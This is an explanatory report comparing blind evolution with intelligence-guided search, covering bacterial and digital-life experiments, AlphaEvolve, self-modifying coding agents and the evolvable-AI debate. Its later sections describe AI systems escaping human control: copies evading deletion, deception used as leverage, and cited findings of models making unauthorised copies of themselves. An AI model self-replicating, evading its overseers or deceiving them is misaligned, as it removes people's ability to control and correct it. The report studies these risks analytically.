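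After about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population began to eat citrate, a change the power law doesn't describe. Citrate had been in the flasks from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, Lenski and colleagues later traced the ability to a duplication that put a copy of an existing transporter gene next to a DNA sequence that switches genes on in the presence of oxygen. Earlier mutations had made the change more likely, and after later mutations made it more useful, the population grew several times larger. The bacteria reused a gene they already had, which makes this much like the regeneration process that Chatterjee and colleagues describe.

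The wait was long partly because of the experimental conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for bacteria that could eat citrate and isolated 46 such mutants in separate trials, some after as few as 12 generations. Like plant breeders, they chose the trait and left only the mutations to chance.

A flask with the same food every day may also be a poor place to look for acceleration, since the bacteria have only one problem to solve. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) gave another species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, more reason to change how it evolves by making lineages switch back and forth between two forms. Lineages that failed to switch in time died out and were replaced by copies of successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times more often than usual, and mutations there switched the bacteria from one form to the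 other. These bacteria seemed to anticipate the next change, although the selection that produced them had no foresight.

This result is better evidence for the evolutionary view than the higher mutation rates in Lenski's flasks, because the search improved in a particular direction. But the bacteria became faster at returning to two forms their lineage had already taken, whereas an accelerating technology would have to become faster at finding new things.

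### Programs that copy themselves

Computers can run far more generations than a laboratory can, and researchers can choose the rules. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and only copied itself, with occasional errors. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also mentions symbiosis among the behaviours that evolved.

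Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time if they perform useful calculations. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it to study the evolution of EQU, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and needs many instructions to work together. When they also rewarded simpler operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did. The same difference separates MacKay's model, in which partial success raises fitness, from the flat landscape that Chatterjee and colleagues studied. But the researchers had chosen the rewards for the simpler steps, and they already knew that EQU could be built from such steps.

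Tierra and Avida start with a replicator that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a tiny language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated them again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and no one scored them. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds.

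Replicators rarely seemed to be present from the start, since only three of 1,000 short runs (128 rounds each) ended in a takeover. They also arose about as often without random mutations, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators came mainly from programs changing one another.

Two years later, some of the same researchers revised that conclusion. Working in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) had a better way to detect a replicator before it spread, so they could count how many programs different methods tried before finding one.

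| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Entirely random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| Random, with about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction among programs did six times as well as uniform random guessing, but worse than random guessing from a better mix of bytes. Replicators still needed interaction to spread. Knierim and colleagues therefore think the soup isn't an unusually powerful way to search and is a poor model of how organisms exchange genes.

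The last row also shows how much a little knowledge helps. The researchers added the number 64 because each program is 64 bytes long, and a program that contains this number can more easily copy itself to the right place in its neighbour. Adding it made the search almost five times faster. The variations were still random, but people who understood the problem had chosen which ones were likely. When each byte had only a 1 in 100 chance of changing each time, the search needed 440 million programs with uniform mutations and about a million with the best mix.

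Length matters for self-replicating programs as it does for genes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator emerged from random programs. They then designed a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator. None emerged there either, although replicators they inserted by hand often took over. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 25 bytes, so a blind search won't find a particular one unless some intermediate strings are also useful.

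Once replicators take over, progress slows. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw continued competition and change, but in one version the replicators stayed broadly similar, and very short ones hardly changed. Tierra and its successors also stopped producing novelty. In 1998, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared several such systems with the fossil record and found that evolutionary activity kept growing in the fossils but not in the simulations.

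Researchers call the missing property open-endedness, meaning that a system keeps producing new kinds of things. They disagree about why simulations lack it. One suggestion is that the programs have too little to do. In a soup where programs succeed only by copying themselves, a short, reliable copier gains nothing by becoming anything else. On Earth, trees gave other species something to climb, and flowers gave insects something to eat, so each new kind of organism created problems and opportunities for others. If this is right, reproduction should produce more interesting behaviour in a richer environment. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall, 2021) reports creative behaviour in Atari games and robot simulations where organisms had to survive and reproduce but received no other reward. However, people had designed those games,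 and the organisms couldn't add new ones.

Another suggestion is that the rules are too rigid. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the 2024 soup, where a fixed interpreter runs every program, with the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, who experimented with populations of self-copying numbers on an early computer in the 1950s. Complex structures emerged from simple elements in his system, and researchers could vary the rules by which the elements interacted. But life on Earth has kept producing new things for billions of years under fixed laws of physics, so fixed rules can't be the whole problem unless they are also too simple. Scale may also matter, since the entire 2024 soup fits into eight megabytes.

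Some newer systems evolve problems along with solutions. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps generating new obstacle courses for simulated walkers and moves walkers between courses. Skills learned on other courses let some walkers cross terrain that the same training method couldn't teach walkers to cross directly. But the courses could contain only the stumps, gaps and slopes that POET's designers had provided for.

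It is also hard to say when a system has produced something new. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that a system is open-ended if its products continue to surprise an observer who can still learn from them. The same year Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used an AI model trained on images and text as the observer, and searched for simulations that kept producing patterns the model rated as new. Some of the simulations they found scored better than the Game of Life. Recent research increasingly uses AI to judge novelty, and some also uses language models to write the variations.

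No artificial system has clearly shown the open-endedness of life on Earth. The reason may only be that the computers were too small and the worlds too simple. But anyone who claims that copying, variation and selection are enough for accelerating technology would still have to explain why artificial systems with little else stop producing new things.

### The wheel

Technology evolves among people, who can do more than bacteria even when they don't understand a design. Many traditional tools are very well made, but their makers may not have needed a good theory. Each generation could have copied the best tools, changed them a little and kept whatever worked.

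In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Participants had five attempts to make the wheel go faster. Weights near the centre make the wheel easier to turn, and the balance between the weights affects how quickly it starts.

The participants formed chains of five. Each person saw the previous person's last two wheels and how fast each had gone. There were 14 such chains, and in another 14 the participants could also pass on a written theory of what made a wheel fast.

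Over five generations the average speed rose from about 124 metres per hour to about 146. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains had achieved nearly three quarters of the possible improvement. Each participant also took a test in which they predicted which of two wheels would go faster. Scores did not rise along the chain, so the last participants understood the wheels no better than the first, even though their own wheels were much faster.

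Inheriting a written theory didn't help people build faster wheels either. The theories usually covered only one of the two causes, and the people who received them tended to explore that cause and neglect the other. They ended up understanding the first cause better but the second one worse.

François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021, but in their chains, understanding increased along with the speed of the wheel. They argue that when people copy a good wheel, they work out something about why it is good. They call this ability technical reasoning and think it is important for the growth of technology. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as understanding, because the two studies tested it differently, and a person might have a practical sense of which wheels are good before being able to answer questions about them.

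Evidence from outside the laboratory falls somewhere in between. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed Hadza men in Tanzania, who make and use powerful bows. The men understood some of the mechanics that affect how well a bow works but not others, and their knowledge alone would not explain how good the bows were.

The wheel experiment shows that technology can improve without a correct theory of how it works, but not that it can improve without intelligence. The participants knew what a wheel was for and could tell a fast one from a slow one. They remembered what they had tried and had a reason, even if wrong, for each new attempt. Derex and colleagues had also limited them to moving the weights, whereas someone outside the laboratory could have made the track steeper.

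Five generations on one wheel also can't show acceleration, because the best possible wheel was only about 25 per cent faster than the average one at the start. A later paper by Derex (2022) distinguishes improving a technology that uses known natural phenomena from discovering new phenomena to use. Moving the weights on a wheel is improvement, while putting a steam engine on it required discovery. He argues that the open-ended growth of human technology comes mainly from discovery, and that the two processes make different demands on the mind. His wheel experiment is evidence that people can improve a technology without much understanding, but not that they can discover new phenomena that way.

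## What changes when an AI model proposes the variations

The people in the wheel experiment didn't understand wheels well, but they didn't move the weights at random. Researchers have since built systems in which a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text and code, makes the guesses and an ordinary program selects among them. Unlike the history of technology, these systems can be rerun with changes. Researchers can use a weaker model, or stop the search from building on its earlier results, and see how much worse it does.

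### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system, which comes from Google DeepMind. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring program that runs any candidate and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier programs, and a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt, together with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
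3. Have a language model write changes to the parent.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Store promising programs in the archive with their scores, and start again.

High scorers are more likely to become parents, but the archive keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all systems of this kind share essentially the same loop. This loop meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, but the mutations aren't blind.

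*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Google system, ran a similar loop with blind mutations. It evolved programs that learn to tell objects apart in tiny pictures, starting with empty programs and 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level. A mutation inserted or deleted a random instruction, changed part of an instruction, or scrambled a whole section of the program. In each cycle, the system typically drew ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually mutated the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

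In this space, programs that can learn even a trivial task may be as rare as one in 10¹². Evolution still found some because each test took very little compute. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so 100 to 1,000 cores running for five days could test between about 90 billion and 4 trillion programs. The search rediscovered small neural networks, and then several techniques that human researchers already used to improve them. Random search without selection couldn't make enough progress.

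AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, needed millions. The difference can't be credited to better guesses alone, because the systems worked on different problems and their trials aren't comparable. AlphaEvolve's test of a single program can run for about 100 hours of computing time.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

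AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them takes up much of AI systems' computing time. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications for this size, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Some other methods also use fewer than 49, but they don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve also set records for 13 other matrix sizes.

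AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods directly. The program behind these results took 15 successive mutations to develop from a standard starting point. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent, often by a very small margin.

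Google has also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Another program made an important calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this closes the loop that I. J. Good described, in which machines improve machines, but the gain is small.

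The experiments most relevant to the dispute between evolution and intelligence are those in which Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system. In one version, the language model received the same starting program every time and was never given its earlier successes. This version did worse on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In another version, only a small language model wrote the changes. It also did worse on matrix multiplication, the only problem they tried it on. Removing the background information from the prompt worsened results on both problems.

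So both accumulation and intelligence contributed. The results don't show how much each contributed, partly because they appear only as curves on a chart, averaged over three runs. The experiments also didn't remove either one completely. Without evolution, the researchers could still pick the best of many attempts, and the small model was still a language model. The researchers didn't test random edits, probably because a random edit to a program hundreds of lines long would almost always break it.

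### Agents that rewrite themselves

In AlphaEvolve, the programs that evolve are separate from the model that changes them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

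Each evolving coding agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code that gives the model its tools and organises its work. A parent agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

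After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements were sensible engineering rather than new science. They included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

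In the first of two comparisons, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so the system always modified the latest working agent. One bad change could then handicap every later agent, and the results were worse. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the best agent at each step would have missed the eventual winner. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a "greedy" version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, presumably one that always builds on the best agent so far, reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench.

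In the second comparison, the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is better evidence for a self-improving search than anything in Lenski's experiment, where bacteria that evolved high mutation rates adapted only somewhat faster. The search produced agents that were better at searching, and using them made a lasting difference within the run.

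But it doesn't show acceleration. Shorter doubling times are hard to detect with a score that can't exceed 100 per cent, and one run took about two weeks. The system's builders also fixed the rules for choosing parents, and the language model stayed the same throughout. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model into the original agent, its score fell only from 20 to 19 per cent. Putting the newer model into the evolved agent raised its score from 50 to 59.5 per cent. Better code and a better model therefore seem to reinforce each other, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

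Several successors automate more of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. *EvoX* (2026) has a language model redesign the rules for choosing parents and deciding how much to change them. These systems come closer to Kurzweil's picture of an evolutionary process that improves its own methods, but people still decide what counts as an improvement.

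### How much selection adds

Later experiments suggest that selection matters less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods that don't favor high-scoring programs as parents. One generates many independent programs with a language model and takes the best. The other generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier ones that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

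With a budget of 20 dollars per problem, the independent guesses matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batches did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, so a few of these results could be luck, but its added complexity gave it no clear advantage.

This doesn't quite contradict the AlphaEvolve experiments, because the batches still build on earlier programs, only without preferring the better ones. In machine learning competitions, the batches matched or beat a system called AIDE on six of ten tasks, while the independent guesses did so on only two. Accumulation seems to matter more than the choice of parents. The budgets were also small. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve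 reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had far more computing power and more expert advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from evolution.

Other results from 2026 favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide the capacity of a mobile network among its users. Every method got 64 proposals per run from the same small language model. Independent guesses improved little after the first few, but all three evolutionary versions kept improving. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a search that changes the program while the model stays fixed, and claims that it beats both repeated guessing and more complicated evolutionary methods. The paper also reports that sampling programs from a model worked better than randomly changing the model's weights.

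A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that selection makes up for poor guesses. If a strong model's first few attempts are already close to the best possible answer, selection can improve little on them. Selection matters more when the model is weak or the problem needs many steps, because the search then has to keep partial successes and build on them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying model strength and the type of selection together across many problems.

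*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 of these searches, run on four systems for 100 rounds each. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, so most of the effort went into branches that didn't produce it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were identical to ones they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. A language model's guesses are evidently not very well guided, though random mutation wastes far more effort.

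Much of the late progress also came from tuning the numbers in programs whose useful structures the models had found early. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numbers, using a much simpler, standard method with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the entire run.

### What people supplied

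Much of the progress in these experiments depended on work people did before the search began. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible bound in an "uncertainty inequality", and every method improved the best known value there from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement almost twenty times as large as the first.

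Expert hints helped too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes advice about where to put large and small circles. It found its developers' best known result in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find hidden constraints and scoring methods that would lead it to valid solutions.

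The language models also owe their abilities to human work. In Gideoni's experiments, their training data ended before AlphaEvolve appeared, so they hadn't memorised its answers, but they had learned from a vast number of programs and papers that people wrote. In Pelleriti's runs, changes that brought in an outside software library were the most likely to raise a score, although the automatic labels for this type of change were unreliable. These systems aren't examples of selection working alone, as a defender of the evolutionary view might claim, or of machines working without people, as a defender of machine intelligence might.

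The gains may also level off. Pelleriti and colleagues describe a typical run as a "jackpot" followed by a flat stretch. A better language model may start another rise, but so far better models have come mostly from companies spending more on staff and chips, not from these loops.

### Why the score is the bottleneck

Each round of the loop needs a score, and the search can't be better than the program that provides it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve can therefore work only in areas of science where such a program exists, which include much of computer science and some of mathematics. For example, a computer can instantly check whether circles overlap, but not whether a theory of ageing is true.

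Selection also favours whatever raises the score, including luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design ways for a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions, partly because the search had picked designs that happened to do well on a small, noisy test. All of these designs did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. On Pelleriti's programming problems, two of the four systems did well on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones in at least 30 per cent of cases.

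A language model can help score designs, and AlphaEvolve sometimes uses one to judge qualities such as simplicity. But if the same kind of model both proposes and judges a design, the same mistake can affect both steps and go undetected.

Physical machines are harder to score than code. A program runs the same way on a thousand computers, but two copies of a robot's gripper may behave differently, and grippers get dirty and wear out. Building one takes time and material, and a failed test can destroy it. Simulation avoids these problems where it is accurate. Google could score its rule for assigning jobs by replaying records of its own data centres, and measurements after it introduced the rule confirmed the result. Factories have no such complete record of friction, dust and bent parts. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which most work on building better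 machines currently requires.

### The price of an improvement

Suppose one blind variation in a million is useful, but one in a hundred of a language model's proposals is. On average, a blind search then needs a million tests for each improvement and a guided search needs a hundred. If the tests run one after another, the time this takes depends on how long each test lasts:

| Time per test | Blind search | Guided search |
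|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 4 days |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 100 days |
| 1 month | 83,000 years | 8 years |

A blind search is slow but possible when the software being tested runs quickly. It is hopeless when each variation is a machine that takes a day to build and test, unless thousands of tests can run at once. Good guesses are therefore most valuable where testing is slowest, which is also where these systems have been used least.

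Comparing costs in dollars gives a similar result. ShinkaEvolve produced 25 to 40 proposals per dollar, so a hundred cost about 3 dollars, while random mutations cost almost nothing. In this example, the blind search is cheaper only if a test costs less than about three millionths of a dollar. AutoML-Zero's tests cost far less than that, a few billionths of a dollar each if a processor core costs 5 cents an hour. But if every test uses a 100-dollar part, the blind search costs 100 million dollars per improvement and the guided one about 10,000 dollars.

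In both cases, the process is still variation, testing and selection. Testing is still needed because the model can't predict which of its 100 proposals will work. Those who think evolution is essential are right that this loop remains. But intelligence makes the search 10,000 times as efficient in this example, which is enough to make an otherwise useless method practical for most physical technology.

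This is a one-time gain, which raises k but not e. Progress accelerates only if improvements reduce the number of tests that later ones need. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 tests and each one after that takes 1 per cent fewer than the last. Any number of improvements would then fit into 10,000 tests, and a finite limit of this kind produces a singularity. If each improvement instead takes 1 per cent more tests than the last, the number needed doubles after 70 improvements and progress keeps slowing down. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence of improvements making later ones easier, while the flat stretches in Pelleriti's runs look more like improvements getting harder.

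Even in the favourable case, better guessing would stop helping after about 460 improvements, because every proposal would then work and the search would still need one test for each. A more intelligent machine could then speed up the search only by proposing larger improvements or by making the tests faster, cheaper or more numerous.

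## Whether AI software already evolves on its own

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve programs, but people choose the tests, pay for the computers and can stop the search at any time. For evolution to drive a singularity without those people, AI software would have to copy itself and pass on its traits with some variation, and its environment would have to determine which variants survived. Some researchers think this could begin soon, well before any machine is as intelligent as a person.

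### Evolvable AI

The current debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Selection usually produces organisms that are selfish in the sense that they survive and multiply at the expense of others, whether or not they want anything. Altruism can evolve among relatives or among organisms that repay favours. According to *The Selfish Machine?*, a critique by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking.

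In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels made a more detailed case in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The evolving unit might be a prompt, a model, or an agent made of a model plus its code and memory.

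Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Developers' evolutionary searches fit this scenario. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a goal, and variants spread only because they are good at spreading. Tierra, the computer world in which parasites evolved, is a small, safely confined example. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that hyper-parasites, immunity, a primitive form of sex and cooperation among programs appeared after the parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that we should expect selfish behaviour by default in such an ecosystem.

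They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but they worry that it could turn into the other scenario. Any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, which is how antibiotics produce resistant bacteria.

Suppose a program makes ten copies of itself every day and then shuts down, and defenders delete 95 per cent of the copies. If all the programs are identical, each leaves half a surviving copy on average, and a population of a million dwindles to about one in 20 days. But if one of the million is a variant that is harder to detect, and the defenders delete only 80 per cent of its copies, it leaves two copies a day and has about a million descendants after 20 days.

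### Traits that AI can inherit or borrow

Copies of a trained model inherit everything it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built up at work. Pope took this inheritance of learning as a reason not to expect a sudden jump in AI ability, but Müller and colleagues expect it to make AI evolve much faster than animals do.

Inherited improvements can also come from more than one parent. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions two methods from the PNAS article, adapters and merging. An adapter is a small set of changes that developers can attach to a model without replacing the rest of it. Merging combines the numbers inside two or more models to make a single model.

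AI might also gain new functions by copying existing code. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire resistance genes from quite different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutations, as the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for it in a public library.

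Copying finished functions would remove the limit that Chatterjee and colleagues found on blind selection, because a program that copies a function doesn't have to start within a few steps of it.

However, the speed comes from intelligence. People wrote the code in the library, and the model needs enough intelligence to choose the piece that fits its own situation. Boudry and Friederich use the same facts to argue that AI development isn't very Darwinian. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most Darwinian cases, changes are small and undirected, and each lineage inherits only from its own ancestors. When engineers make large, deliberate changes and improvements spread between lineages, natural selection explains less of the result.

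They also apply this to self-improving AI. They see no reason to expect an AI system that planned its own successors to be any blinder than people breeding animals or plants, since its foresight would shape the successors' features. In this report's terms, such a system would carry out a guided search. Evolvable AI is therefore a poor example of evolution without intelligence, even if it turns out to be possible and fast.

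### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches or surpasses people. They call the second threshold arbitrary, though most warnings about AI concern it.

They argue that evolution can do harm without intelligence. The rabies virus can't think, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives a more direct reason for concern in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so a system that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people depend on.

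*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article, made a similar point about physical machines. Robots that evolve and are as intelligent as animals could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

These are good reasons to think that evolving software could be dangerous without being very intelligent, but weaker reasons to expect it to cause a singularity. A program that uses stolen computing time to copy itself doesn't advance technology. It may even get simpler, as in Tierra, where parasites succeeded by losing code. For evolving AI to accelerate technology, its survival would have to depend on solving new and harder problems, and no artificial system has yet produced the open-ended novelty this requires.

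### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conditions are so easy to meet that we can't use them to predict what will evolve. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet the result is often a gentle and obedient animal, because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates. By this test, AI is still domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild. OpenAI also decided when to release it.

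They point out that domesticated animals and software can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Müller and colleagues find the comparison between AI development and cattle breeding falsely reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk yield, which doesn't help a cow escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that has let people control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for power, since programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control.

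Chess is a weak example because skill at chess doesn't help a program do anything else. Many AI agents can write code and operate computers, which are skills a system would need to copy itself. Boudry's general point about desire is better, but selection doesn't require desires, and rabies has none. It only requires that some variants leave more copies than others. He could reply that rabies got its abilities from a very long period of selection in the wild, and no AI has been through anything like it.

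They also disagree about whether anyone controls the selection. Companies publish the weights of some models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and anyone can then copy and change them. Even if the company selected for obedience, websites may select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals for whatever helps them attack. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to thousands of medieval farmers each breeding crops as they chose. He adds that AI is less likely to evolve in any one direction when many breeders have different tastes. Harm done by an AI that criminals bred would come from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

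Whether AI software already evolves on its own is partly a question of definition, but the answer affects what governments can do. A government can regulate a website or arrest a criminal who breeds dangerous AI, but it would have nobody to arrest if the software reproduced by itself.

In July 2026, PNAS printed a short version of Boudry's case, *Domesticated, not feral*, along with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that even breeding under human control can go wrong. People can only judge a complicated system by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but with a hundred million uses a day, it would happen about a hundred times daily.

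Boudry admits the risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. However, dogs differ from one another, so a hidden fault in one is unlikely to be in all of them, whereas millions of copies of a model share the same fault.

Müller and colleagues also think an AI that deceives people gains leverage over them and could use it to acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and produce lies where a human story would contain them. For deception to be Darwinian, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but companies currently select against deception by retraining models that deceive. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that deception has evolved,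 but an AI that misled its operators by imitating a fictional character would still have misled them, and if it then began to replicate, evolution could follow.

The two sides mostly agree about what to do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, and he thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is limited reassurance, since a parasite can still kill a large share of its hosts.

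Their remaining disagreement is about how soon this could happen. Müller and colleagues asked in April whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of wild selection, while AI has only been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people knew how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated the risks more strictly. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't delay action against serious threats. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record, because opponents of nuclear power used it and the fossil fuels burned instead killed tens of thousands of people. These arguments don't settle how close AI is to evolving without human control, which depends on what current systems can do.

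### Copying

Copying a file is easy, but an AI system that lived independently would have to obtain computing power, get its own weights onto new machines, start running there and keep running. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure these skills separately. The institute found that the five models it tested weren't a credible threat. They succeeded at many of the tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

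AI models' success rate on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent two years later, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The Institute ran the tests in simplified, controlled settings and cautioned against assuming that models would succeed in real conditions.

One reason for caution is that a system has to succeed at every step. Suppose replication takes ten steps, a failure at any step ends the attempt, and each step is equally hard:

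| Success at each step | Success at all ten | Attempts per copy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 60% | 0.6% | 165 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

The Institute's percentages don't correspond directly to the rates in this table, because its tasks vary in difficulty and a real system might retry a failed step. But the table shows why a model could pass most of the tests and still almost never replicate. That could change quickly, since raising the success rate at each step from 60 to 90 per cent makes replication nearly 60 times as likely.

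Müller and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that AI systems can already replicate themselves in full. In the first, from 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, some using models small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues add that systems have replicated themselves without explicit instructions. They cite the second, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), as evidence that models can make unauthorised copies of themselves.

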